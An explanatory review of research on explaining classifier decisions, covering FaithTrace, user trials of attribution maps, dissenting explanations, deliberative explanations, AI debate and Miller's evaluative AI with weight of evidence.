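Maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's decision, but often not which features of those parts mattered. If a map highlights a bird's wing, the model may have used its colour, shape or feathers. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduced FaithTrace, a method that instead reports short phrases such as "orange mottled plumage".

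An image classifier turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, z, then computes a score for each class from z. FaithTrace looks for phrases that would raise the score of the predicted class if z changed slightly to fit them better.

1. It translates z into the number space of CLIP, a separate model trained to give similar numbers to pictures and texts that match. The translation is a simple linear function, which Yamauchi and colleagues fitted on a fifth of the training photographs in ImageNet, a large collection in a thousand classes.
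2. It collects 130 candidate phrases. A language model that knows only the predicted class writes 100 of them, and a second model that also sees the photograph writes 30.
3. For each phrase t, it finds the direction v in which z would have to move to match the phrase better, scaled to length one.
4. It calculates how fast the score g of the predicted class rises as z moves in that direction, and reports the phrases with the highest values.

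The quantity in the last step is a directional derivative:

influence of t = ∇g(z) · v

The value is positive if a small move towards the phrase raises the class score, and negative if it lowers the score. Older methods choose the phrase that best matches either the picture itself or one generated to show the features the model used. But a phrase can match a picture well without affecting the prediction.

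Yamauchi and colleagues also tested FaithTrace on 100 misclassified images for each of five classifiers. When each method reported its top three phrases, at most 2% of FaithTrace's phrases had a negative influence on the wrong class the classifier had chosen. For Text-To-Concept, which matches phrases to the whole picture, it was 25% to 50%, depending on the classifier.

In one error, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. The older methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", which could describe almost any bird and had a slightly negative influence (−0.009). FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat", with an influence of 0.059. Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the classifier had probably learned to associate that setting with the species. A developer could check this by putting the jay on a different background and running the classifier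 again.

FaithTrace's scores are less impressive than they look, because it selects phrases by their influence and one of the two measures of success is that same influence. The other measure takes larger steps in the same directions and compares the predicted class with its nearest rival. Both therefore strongly favor FaithTrace. High influence also shows only that more of a feature would raise the class score, not that the feature produced the prediction.

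The list of candidate phrases is a further problem for explaining errors, because FaithTrace can't report a phrase that isn't on it. Yamauchi and colleagues admit that the list may lack the right phrase. Both models that write it are given the predicted class and asked for features that help to recognise that class. Wetlands are an obvious answer for a heron, but a model asked what helps to identify a benign mole would be unlikely to suggest a clinic's sticker.

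Yamauchi and colleagues also did not test whether these phrases helped people understand the classifiers better. A zoologist who reads "wetland habitat" might realise at once what went wrong, but someone who doesn't know the bird might take it as a sensible reason for the answer.

### Whether users notice a bad explanation

The main objection to relying on faithful reports is that users may see a bad reason and not react to it. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,058 people recruited online. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups also saw a model's estimate, and some saw a map of the pixels that supposedly influenced it.

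These maps came in three kinds. "Strong" maps came from the model that made the estimates and focused on the eyes, the mouth and lines in the face. "Spurious" maps came from another model, which Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age, and they often highlighted the background as well as the face. "Random" maps did not depend on the photograph and marked spots near its border. The estimates always came from the strong model, so only the quality of the maps varied. Participants received a short guide to reading the maps and were told to consider them.

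| | Average error of the guesses (years) | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 | – |
| Estimate only | 8.4 | – |
| Estimate and strong map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

Chu and colleagues measured trust as the gap between a participant's guess and the model's estimate. Neither kind of faulty map widened that gap significantly, even for faces where the estimate was poor. Participants rated the random maps only slightly lower than the strong ones. Some noticed the problem, and one described the highlighted areas as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". Another thought the model did a poor job of recognising faces but went along with it because the ages sounded about right. Participants who saw no map, and were introduced to the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, did as well as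 those who saw the strong maps, with an average error of 8.0 years.

The trial doesn't prove that bad explanations have no effect, since its margin of error allowed for random maps widening the gap by as much as a year and a half. The rating question also combined two things, whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. More importantly, the faulty maps didn't faithfully report how the model made its estimates. The model was still just as accurate, so participants lost nothing by ignoring a bad map and using the estimates anyway. The results do show that people can rate an obviously bad explanation as fairly reasonable and keep using the model's estimates.

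An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had 60 students review 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled "cat" or "dog". Some saw highlights on distinctive features such as ears and snouts, some saw highlights mostly on the background or nondescript fur, and some saw none. The system was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the other half. At both accuracy levels, students who saw the background or fur highlighted underestimated how often the system was right.

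Several differences could account for this. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could focus on the highlights, and those who saw them had to rate every one. Guessing an age is hard, and people who are unsure have more reason to rely on the estimate. But even the students' reaction fell short of what supporters of faithful reports want. The students became too pessimistic about a system whose answers they had just seen, and the odd highlights were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones. Nourani and colleagues point out that an odd explanation may still be faithful.

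People also seem to judge written reasoning by its answer. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), agreement with the model's output was the strongest influence on users' trust, even when the reasoning they read was flawed. People who agreed and trusted more also detected fewer of the flaws. This is a problem for the idea that readers will notice a fault if the explanation shows it, because someone who has accepted a wrong answer is then less likely to find the mistake behind it.

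Designers can also show users a lot of true information that doesn't explain how the model reached its decision. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicts everyone will pass (94.8%). One group of participants saw only a candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and profiles of similar candidates.

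The people who saw the most followed 89.3% of the model's errors, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. Of the 28 who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in each of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule, but Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out anything that would reveal it, so the experiment is not evidence against faithful reports. A faithful report for this model would take one line, and few people could miss what was wrong with it. But an ordinary user cannot tell whether a report is complete or just an impressive selection of facts.

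### One case or many

A defender of faithful reports can reply that these experiments tested the wrong readers. Chu and colleagues themselves suggest that attributions may be more useful to researchers than to people who make decisions with a model. If a map marks the snow behind one wolf, that could be a fluke, or the snow might have mattered only a little. A developer can look for a pattern across many pictures, change the input to see what happens, and retrain the model.

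Ribeiro and colleagues found direct evidence for the value of seeing many cases. They returned to the newsgroup classifier and made a second version with many of the irrelevant words removed from its training data. The original did better on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on websites they had collected separately (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, compared the two classifiers' explanations for a few posts and were good at picking the version that would work better in the real world, even though it had the lower test score.

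People chose the better classifier more often when they saw posts selected for their explanations than when they saw random ones. To select the posts, Ribeiro and colleagues gave each word an importance based on how heavily it counted across all the explanations. They then repeatedly added the post whose explanation contributed new words with the greatest total importance. In a further test, people marked words that the original classifier should not use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes of work in total, the classifier did much better on the new websites.

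But seeing many cases doesn't always help. Colin and colleagues also ran their prediction task on ordinary ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had misclassified. They divided people's accuracy with explanations by their accuracy without, averaged over the sessions, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. The six methods scored between 1.06 and 1.34 for huskies and wolves, but only between 0.90 and 1.00 for the ImageNet photographs, where Grad-CAM went from best to worst. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the conclusion that no attribution method seems to be useful for understanding failures of this kind.

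The likely reason is that the husky classifier made all its mistakes in the same way, while a good classifier makes different mistakes for different reasons. More faithful maps may not solve this, because Colin and colleagues report that none of the standard measures of faithfulness predicted which methods would help people. Map complexity and the difficulty of telling what feature a highlighted region stood for were better predictors of failure. Phrases like "wetland habitat" might make the feature clearer, but this still needs to be tested on people.

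The reply therefore holds for systematic faults, which developers can find and fix. Users may also be better served by learning about these faults from developers than by having to spot them in individual explanations. Knowing the model's rule helped participants in the husky experiment, who learned it from maps and then applied it to new photographs without maps. Developers who find the sticker in hundreds of explanations can retrain the classifier, or warn dermatologists to photograph the mole before anyone attaches a sticker. A dermatologist who has been warned knows what to look for in the next photograph, whereas one who has only her own patient's report must notice the sticker among the other reasons and realise what it means. But when a classifier errs for reasons that a dermatologist would accept, neither she nor the developers will find anything odd in the report.

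## The view that an explanation should include the case against the decision

Supporters of challenging explanations want predictions to come with reasons against them as well as reasons for them. Those reasons can include evidence the classifier ignored. A faithful report mentions a dark patch on the skin only if it affected the score, but a second model that took the patch into account could still flag it. A dermatologist who finds nothing odd in the report may then look at the patch again, consider what else it could mean, and change her mind.

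### Explanations as arguments for one side

Earlier research had shown that different explanation methods often give conflicting accounts of the same prediction, and that equally accurate models can disagree about the same input. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) therefore treat an explanation as an argument for a prediction rather than the one true account of it. They compare the user of a classifier to a judge, who can be swayed too easily by a single argument. Courts hear the other side as a matter of due process, and Reingold and colleagues want to give users the same protection.

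Their definition needs two classifiers, f and g, and an input x:

e(g, x) is a dissenting explanation for e(f, x) if f(x) ≠ g(x)

Here e(f, x) is an explanation, by any method, of f's prediction for x. In the invented case, f scores the mole as benign. Suppose another classifier, g, scores it as melanoma, mainly because of the dark patch. An attribution that shows this is a dissenting explanation. The definition doesn't require g to be right, or even to be a good classifier. A dissenting explanation is also a supporting explanation of g's prediction, so it can have all the faults of supporting explanations.

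### Getting a second model to disagree

Reingold and colleagues used 1,600 short reviews of Chicago hotels. Half came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers who had seen only a hotel's name and website wrote the other half. The classifiers had to tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones.

Good classifiers seldom disagree. When there are only two classes, exactly one classifier is wrong in each disagreement, so two classifiers can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. The two models in the user study were right 87% and 79% of the time, so they could have disagreed on up to 34% of the test reviews, but they disagreed on only 10%. Reingold and colleagues tried several ways to produce more disagreement.

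One was to penalise agreement during training. The second model, g, minimises the average over the training reviews of

l(g(x), y) + λ · l(g(x), opposite of f(x))

where l measures how far a prediction is from a given class, y is the correct class, and λ sets how much disagreement matters. If f is wrong about a review, the opposite of its answer is the correct class, so both terms push g towards the truth. If f is right, the second term pushes g towards a mistake.

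Another way was to give a weight of 1 + λ to the training reviews that f gets wrong and keep a weight of 1 for those it gets right. The table compares the two methods on test reviews. The last column is calculated from the others, given that f got 38 of about 320 test reviews wrong.

| Training of the second model | Its accuracy | Reviews on which it disagrees with f | f's errors that it corrects | Disagreements in which it is right |
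|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for agreement, λ = 0 | 88.9% | 8.7% | 40.1% | 55% |
| Penalty for agreement, λ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 16.6% | 35.7% | 26% |
| Extra weight on f's errors, λ = 0 | 85.9% | 8.7% | 28.4% | 39% |
| Extra weight on f's errors, λ = 50 | 82.6% | 14.9% | 40.1% | 32% |

With λ at zero there is no pressure to disagree, and the two starting points differ only because the training runs used different settings. The penalty raised the number of disagreements from about 28 to 53, but g was right in 14 of them, down from 15, so in effect all the extra disagreements were wrong. Weighting f's errors did better, since g was right in about 4 of the 20 extra disagreements.

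Neither method covers most inputs, so Reingold and colleagues also tried to flip the prediction for one chosen review. They added that review to the training set with the opposite label and shrank the rest of the set until the review's label affected the prediction. With 1,280 training reviews, this flipped the prediction 54% of the time. With 320, it worked 91% of the time, and the new model still classified 84% of the test reviews correctly. For a neural network that was already trained, they kept training it on the one review until its prediction changed. Around 80% of reviews flipped within 20 steps, and accuracy stayed near 88%.

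Networks whose prediction flipped in fewer than five steps relied on almost the same words as before. Their lists of most important words before and after the flip had an average overlap of 0.95, where 1 means identical. Such a network has learned hardly anything new about hotel reviews. The same procedure would turn a classifier that correctly calls a mole benign into one that calls it a melanoma, and LIME would then produce reasons for the false alarm.

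### Twenty hotel reviews

For their user study, Reingold and colleagues trained f and g separately, without forcing them to disagree. The main model, f, was a linear classifier that weighs individual words, and g was a small neural network. They used LIME to pick out the 15 most important words for each. The two models disagreed on 32 test reviews, and the researchers chose 20 of these, including 8 that f had got wrong. This lowered f's accuracy from 87% to 60%, about what people achieve unaided. Because g disagreed with f on all 20 reviews, it was wrong about the 12 that f got right.

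Online participants judged whether each review was real. They received some tips for spotting fake reviews and a warning that the AI was not always correct. After excluding people who had failed attention checks, Reingold and colleagues had 178 participants, about 45 in each of four groups. All groups saw the same reviews and the same predictions by f, with different explanations:

- The prediction-only group saw no explanation.
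- The support group saw highlights on the words that counted for f's prediction.
- The dissent group saw what the support group saw, then a line stating that another model predicted the opposite, with highlights on the words that counted for that answer.
- The mixed-evidence group saw f's prediction and all of f's important words, with orange for those that suggested a real review and blue for those that suggested a deceptive one.

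Reingold and colleagues hypothesized that a supporting explanation would make people agree more often with f's wrong predictions, and that a dissenting explanation would reduce that agreement without significantly lowering accuracy.

The first hypothesis failed. The paper's one sentence on it says that overreliance was not greater with the bare prediction than with the explanation, which is the wrong way round. The paper claims support only for the second hypothesis, so the sentence was presumably meant to say that supporting explanations did not raise overreliance above the level for bare predictions. This weakens the courtroom argument a little, because if people overrelied just as much without an explanation, the one-sided argument wasn't what misled them.

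The results supported the second hypothesis. The dissent group accepted significantly fewer of f's eight wrong predictions than the support group did (p < 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that the dissent group also rejected more of f's correct predictions. The dissent group also reported significantly less trust in the AI.

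Reingold and colleagues later gave the same reviews to 45 people with no AI assistance. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well people's answers matched f's, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Unaided people scored 0.115, because they and the model sometimes notice the same signs. The support group scored 0.34. The dissent group was close to the unaided people, and its answers differed significantly from theirs on only one of the 20 reviews.

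Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent taught people not to overrely on the model and to follow their own intuition. The results are equally consistent with a simpler account, that people received two contradictory pieces of advice and ignored both. One participant in the dissent group would "consult the AI briefly, but then go with my own determination". That is a reasonable response to bad advice, but the participant would have done the same if the highlighted words had been nonsense. Showing that the arguments themselves helped would require people to reject f's wrong predictions more often than its right ones, and by a wider margin than they do alone.

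### Why the second model had more effect

The mixed-evidence group also saw words that counted against f's prediction, yet it overrelied significantly more than the dissent group (p = 0.009). Reingold and colleagues take this as evidence that dissent did more than add information or mental effort, but they did not test what caused the difference.

The most likely cause is the second model's verdict. In the mixed-evidence group, the words against the prediction came from the model that had made it, so a participant could assume that the prediction already took them into account and that they were too weak to change it. The dissent group learned that another model had classified the same review the opposite way, which is a reason for doubt even for someone who never looks at the highlighted words. A system could also leave out the verdicts and show only the evidence for each class.

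The presentation also differed, with the dissent group seeing a separate highlighted version of the review for each answer and the mixed-evidence group seeing one version in two colours. A few people in the dissent group said they followed whichever paragraph had more highlighting, which is a poor way to choose between the answers.

A fifth group that saw only the line "Another model predicts that this review is deceptive", without any highlights, would help show whether the highlights reduce overreliance beyond the effect of the disagreement itself. If that group had overrelied as little as the dissent group, the explanation would have contributed nothing. In the dermatologist's case, the line alone would tell her that a second classifier suspects melanoma, while the highlights would tell her to look at the lower edge of the mole, which she can act on.

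### Regions that could belong to another class

*Deliberative Explanations* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2019) takes the challenge from the classifier itself, rather than from a second model, by marking the parts of an image that could belong to more than one class. Wang and Vasconcelos began with a problem much like Rudin's husky and flute example. Grad-CAM's maps of bird photographs tended to cover most of the bird, whichever likely species they were meant to explain.

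Their method produces a list of "insecurities". Each consists of a region and two classes to which the region might belong.

1. For each class, the method computes an attribution map. It computes one more map for a difficulty score, an estimate of how hard the image is to classify.
2. At each location, it picks the three classes with the highest attributions from among the network's top five predictions, and lists the possible pairs.
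3. For each pair of classes a and b, it multiplies three values at every location: the attribution for a, the attribution for b, and the attribution for difficulty.
4. It marks the locations where the product exceeds a threshold.

The product is large only if all three values are large. A location with attributions of 0.8 for one class and 0.7 for the other, and a difficulty of 0.9, gets 0.50. If the attribution for the second class drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.07.

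For one photograph, the network predicted a pelagic cormorant. One of the marked regions showed black legs and a solid black, fan-shaped tail, which two kinds of raven share. Neither of the two classes that share a region's features has to be the predicted one, so a region like this can cast doubt on the prediction by showing features of two other birds.

Wang and Vasconcelos compared three difficulty scores. The first was one minus the classifier's highest class score. The second was the entropy of its class scores, which rises as the scores become more even. The third came from a separate network trained alongside the classifier to predict which images were hard. The third score gave the best results, and Wang and Vasconcelos advise against relying on a classifier's own scores to locate its difficulties.

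Wang and Vasconcelos tested the method on photographs in which people had labelled the parts, because nobody has a list of the regions that confuse a network. The bird collection has 200 species and 15 labelled parts, such as the beak and tail, with descriptions of their colours and shapes. A part counted as ambiguous for two species if its descriptions were among the most similar in the collection. They measured precision, the share of the parts in a marked region that were ambiguous, and recall, the share of the ambiguous parts that the region included. Random regions had a precision of around 20%, and every version of the method did substantially better. On a second collection, of indoor and outdoor scenes, they measured how closely the marked regions matched shared objects. The average overlap was 23.8% with the separate difficulty network, and 21.8% and 20.7% with the classifier's own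 scores. They ran these tests only on the 100 most difficult images in each collection.

They also showed crowdworkers a region and pictures of five classes, and asked which two classes the region could belong to. People chose the same pair as the method for 51.9% of its regions, compared with 26.3% for random crops of the same size, so the marked regions do look ambiguous to people. But the crowdworkers didn't see a prediction or have to decide whether to accept one, so the test doesn't show whether the regions would help anyone catch an error. The part labels have a similar limitation, because they record which birds look alike to people, and a network may confuse two species for some other reason.

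The method would also miss the dark patch on the mole, because it looks for regions that count for both classes and the patch counts for melanoma and against benign. With only two classes, no region can count for both. The method is better suited to telling apart many similar classes, where users have trouble because a beak or a wing could belong to several of them.

In *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (2023), Wang and Vasconcelos later extended the method to regions shared by three or more classes and ranked the regions by how ambiguous they are. They suggest that a system diagnosing emphysema from a lung scan could point the doctor to regions that might also be healthy or show fibrosis.

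The same paper has a method for users who already have a rival class in mind. It highlights the regions of the picture that support the predicted class but not the rival, and shows them next to a picture of the rival, highlighting the regions that support the rival but not the predicted class. Wang and Vasconcelos used these pairs to teach people who could not tell two similar warblers apart. After studying ten pairs, the learners classified 95% of new pictures correctly without help, compared with 77% for learners who had studied whole pictures and 60% for those who had seen random regions highlighted. A contrast between two classes can therefore teach people what to look for. In this test, though, the computer's feedback was based on the correct labels, which are not available when nobody knows whether the prediction is right.

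### Two agents and one image

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) presents the explanation as a debate between two small neural networks. A "proponent" argues for the class the classifier chose, and an "opponent" argues for the runner-up. Their arguments are visual features of the image.

Before the debate, training produces a codebook of typical features for each class and a simpler classifier meant to reproduce the original classifier's answers from codebook entries. For each new image, the agents take turns adding one feature at a time. When an agent receives a feature from the other side, it checks how the feature changes its own score for the predicted class. If the score falls, the agent records the feature as an attack on the prediction. Otherwise, it records the feature as support.

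Two agents can therefore record the same feature in opposite ways, which is why Kori and colleagues call the exchanges "free". In their example, two people are discussing a pizzeria, and one mentions pineapple on the pizza as a reason not to go, while the other takes it as a reason to go. The agents learn which features to present through reinforcement learning, which rewards each agent according to how strongly its score favours its own side. A debate ends when the agents agree about the prediction or when new features add too little to the earlier ones.

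Kori and colleagues used four measures. *Correctness* is how often the simpler classifier gives the true class. *Completeness* is how often its answer, based on the features in the debate, matches the original classifier's prediction. *Consensus* is how often the two agents agree in the end. The *persuasion rate* is how often the opponent ends up with the proponent's initial view. The table gives results for one type of network on photographs of animal and human faces. For the columns marked "some labels wrong", they randomly switched 10% of the labels before training.

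| | Animals, labels correct | Animals, some labels wrong | People, labels correct | People, some labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original classifier | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Correctness | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Completeness | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Consensus | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Persuasion rate | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The completeness scores are high. For classifiers trained on correct labels, the best of the other methods tested, which included Grad-CAM and LIME, scored 0.70 on animals and 0.74 on people.

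The correctness scores are harder to interpret. In the last column, the simpler classifier labeled 91% of the images correctly and the original labeled 61% correctly. If both figures refer to the same images and labels, the two classifiers disagreed on at least 30% of the images. The copy's higher accuracy is a problem for anyone who wants to understand the original classifier's errors, because the copy didn't make many of them.

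The agents also agreed more often when the classifier was less accurate. Kori and colleagues expected this, because wrong labels mix up the features of different classes, and an agent is easier to persuade when its codebook contains the other side's features. A user who watched such a debate might well mistake agreement between the agents for a sign that the prediction was right. Kori and colleagues didn't test the debates on users or report separate results for misclassified images.

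### Debates in which each side can reply

The models in the hotel study never responded to each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a fuller kind of debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

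A counting problem shows why this might be true. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a million and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false. The opponent points to that half, the first debater has to split it in two and give counts again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

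Irving and colleagues generalise this with a result from the theory of computation. They imagine a judge who can do only calculations that a computer finishes quickly. If a single agent presents its answer and evidence, this judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two agents debate and both play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy, because real systems don't play perfectly and people aren't algorithms.

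"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. The judge had learned to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge until it had four or six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The debaters could not alter pixels but could choose ones that gave a false impression. The dishonest debater could try all nine wrong digits, and the honest one won only by beating all of them.

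| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins if the liar must name a digit first | Honest debater wins if the liar can change the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The honest debater did much better when the liar had to commit to one digit, because a fixed claim is easier to attack. A dissenting explanation also makes a fixed claim, since it always argues for a named class.

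A lying debater could easily convince the judge that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9, because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The honest debater could not rule out an 8 by revealing an empty pixel where an 8 would have ink. Similarly, the highlights in the hotel study could mark words in a review but could not show what was missing from it. A challenge made only of highlights therefore cannot express a good reason for doubt that depends on something absent, such as the fatigue that Ribeiro and colleagues' imaginary flu patient didn't have.

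This experiment tests debate under favourable conditions. One debater was always right, the debaters could search through thousands of possible moves, and the judge had no opinions. Human judges do, and Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. They also built a game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. In informal play they found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal experiments for later.

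In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) paired up four models that answer questions about images. Each pair debated only the questions on which its members had given different answers, and each model defended its own answer for two rounds. The judge, a language model that could not see the image, read both models' descriptions of it and the transcript of the debate. In a comparison set-up called consultancy, a single model tried to convince the same judge in a conversation.

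| Model | Accuracy alone on disputed questions | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Judge's accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |

Debate did better than consultancy for all four models, but by less than one percentage point for Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate. When Adhikari and Lapata paired models of very unequal accuracy on one set of questions, both debate and consultancy made answers worse. An opponent that is usually wrong can evidently win too often. The judge was also a language model, told to check arguments for consistency, relevance and sufficient evidence. A busy dermatologist may be less methodical, so we can't tell from these results how well people would do with the same transcripts.

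### When the dissent is wrong

The main objection to this view is that a dissent can be as wrong, and as persuasive, as the prediction it opposes. In the hotel study, the dissenting model was wrong 12 times out of 20, and the main model 8 times. The dissenting model's arguments probably looked no weaker than the main model's, because LIME chose the words for both in the same way, and in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's test LIME's fragments pointed to wrong answers almost as clearly as to right ones.

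A courtroom is a poor model for a dissent that a designer has forced. Irving and colleagues stress that nobody has to lie in their debates, and that two agents may give the same answer if both believe it. A network retrained to flip one prediction, by contrast, always disagrees with it. If the original classifier is right 88% of the time and every prediction comes with a forced dissent, the dissent is wrong 88% of the time. The presence of a dissent also doesn't help the user spot wrong predictions, because every prediction has one.

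Real disagreement is more informative. The first row of the table on training a second model describes one trained with no incentive to disagree with f. f was wrong about 55% of the time when the two models disagreed and about 8% of the time when they agreed. A user who knew this would have good reason to look carefully at the disputed reviews, even before reading either explanation. This is a strong reason to take the case against a decision from an independently trained model, and to show it only when the two models disagree.

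However, that policy would miss most of f's errors. The second model corrected only 40% of them and gave the same wrong answer as f on the other 60%, so there was no opposing answer to show. Penalising agreement didn't solve this, since it made the second model wrongly disagree with f more often and slightly reduced the number of corrections.

Defenders of the courtroom argument can reply that a wrong dissent does little harm if the user can see that it is wrong. That depends on what the user can check. In the digit game, each pixel was a fact about the image, and the other side could answer it. Reingold and colleagues deliberately chose a task, judging hotel reviews, in which explanations could not prove an answer. Nobody can verify that a particular word makes a review deceptive, so participants who saw two opposing arguments could do little except trust one, count the highlights or use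 their own judgment.

A dermatologist can judge the evidence when a second classifier disagrees with the first. If the second predicts melanoma because of a blue-black patch, she can check whether the patch is there, and she knows how much weight to give it. If it predicts melanoma in a harmless mole because of a shadow, she has a fair chance of recognising the shadow. But this helps her only if the classifiers make different mistakes. If both were trained on photographs in which stickers appeared beside benign moles, both may classify a melanoma with a sticker beside it as benign, and she will see no disagreement.

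## The view that a system should give evidence for every option and recommend none

A system that sets out the evidence on every diagnosis doesn't need two classifiers to disagree. It could list the dark patch under "melanoma" even if every model predicted "benign". It also doesn't recommend a diagnosis to the dermatologist.

The main argument for this policy comes from Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always recommends a decision, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you propose, and never recommends a decision. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, all but three chose Prudence. That is weak evidence for the policy, and Miller also cites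 an experiment in which people least liked the designs that best reduced overreliance.

### Recommend and defend

Miller thinks most decision-support systems resemble Bluster. A user who receives an answer and a defence of it can accept or reject the answer, and if she rejects it, the system has little else to offer. Even an explanation of why the system chose A instead of B gives only reasons against B, so she never learns why B might be right. In his view, this leads some users to accept answers blindly and others to dismiss them. He often traces both kinds of bad decision to fixation, looking for evidence about one hypothesis without considering the others.

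He also separates two questions a user has to answer: what is wrong with the patient, and whether the system's reasoning is sound. Explaining a recommendation helps mainly with the second. So when the classifier wrongly labels a mole "benign", the dermatologist may spend her time working out why it did so instead of examining the mole.

Miller bases his alternative on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to pick a few likely hypotheses and then look for evidence for each, and good experts also look for evidence against them. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This is a good reason to let users choose a hypothesis and then show them the evidence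 against it, but it doesn't establish that software can produce the same habit in them.

Researchers had already tried "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see a recommendation, for example by making them wait for it. Miller regards this as a delayed version of Bluster, because the explanation still covers only the machine's recommendation.

### Evaluative AI

Miller calls his own framework evaluative AI. It works roughly as follows:

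1. The system rules out unlikely options. It might keep every class whose probability is close to the highest, without showing the probabilities.
2. The user picks one of the remaining options, or another one she has in mind.
3. The system shows the evidence for and against that option, however likely it is. It can also compare any two options.
4. The user looks at as many options as she likes and makes the decision.

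His example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions, which chooses among seven conditions. It highlights three: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a scaly patch caused by sun damage). When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change). She can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma.

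Miller recommends this approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. It doesn't suit low-stakes decisions such as filtering spam, where people wouldn't want to weigh the evidence on each email.

### Weight of evidence

The framework leaves open how to measure evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence, which builds on work by the statistician I. J. Good. For a hypothesis h and a feature x of the input, it is

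woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

The fraction compares how likely the feature is if the hypothesis is true with how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the feature is no evidence either way. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

Suppose a classifier of this kind had learned these invented figures for the four things in the dermatologist's photograph.

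| Feature | Share of melanomas that have it | Share of benign moles that have it | Ratio | Weight of evidence for melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patch at the edge | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| Nearly symmetrical outline | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Mostly even colour | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Sticker beside the mole | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | −0.92 |

The weights add up to −0.92. If the classifier starts by giving melanoma a probability of 0.60, before considering these features, the starting odds are 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so the new odds are 1.5 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.6. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.38, the same score as before.

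Adding the weights is correct only if the features are independent within each class. If symmetrical moles also tend to be evenly coloured, adding their weights counts much the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues assumed independence in their classifier, although the definition of weight of evidence doesn't require it.

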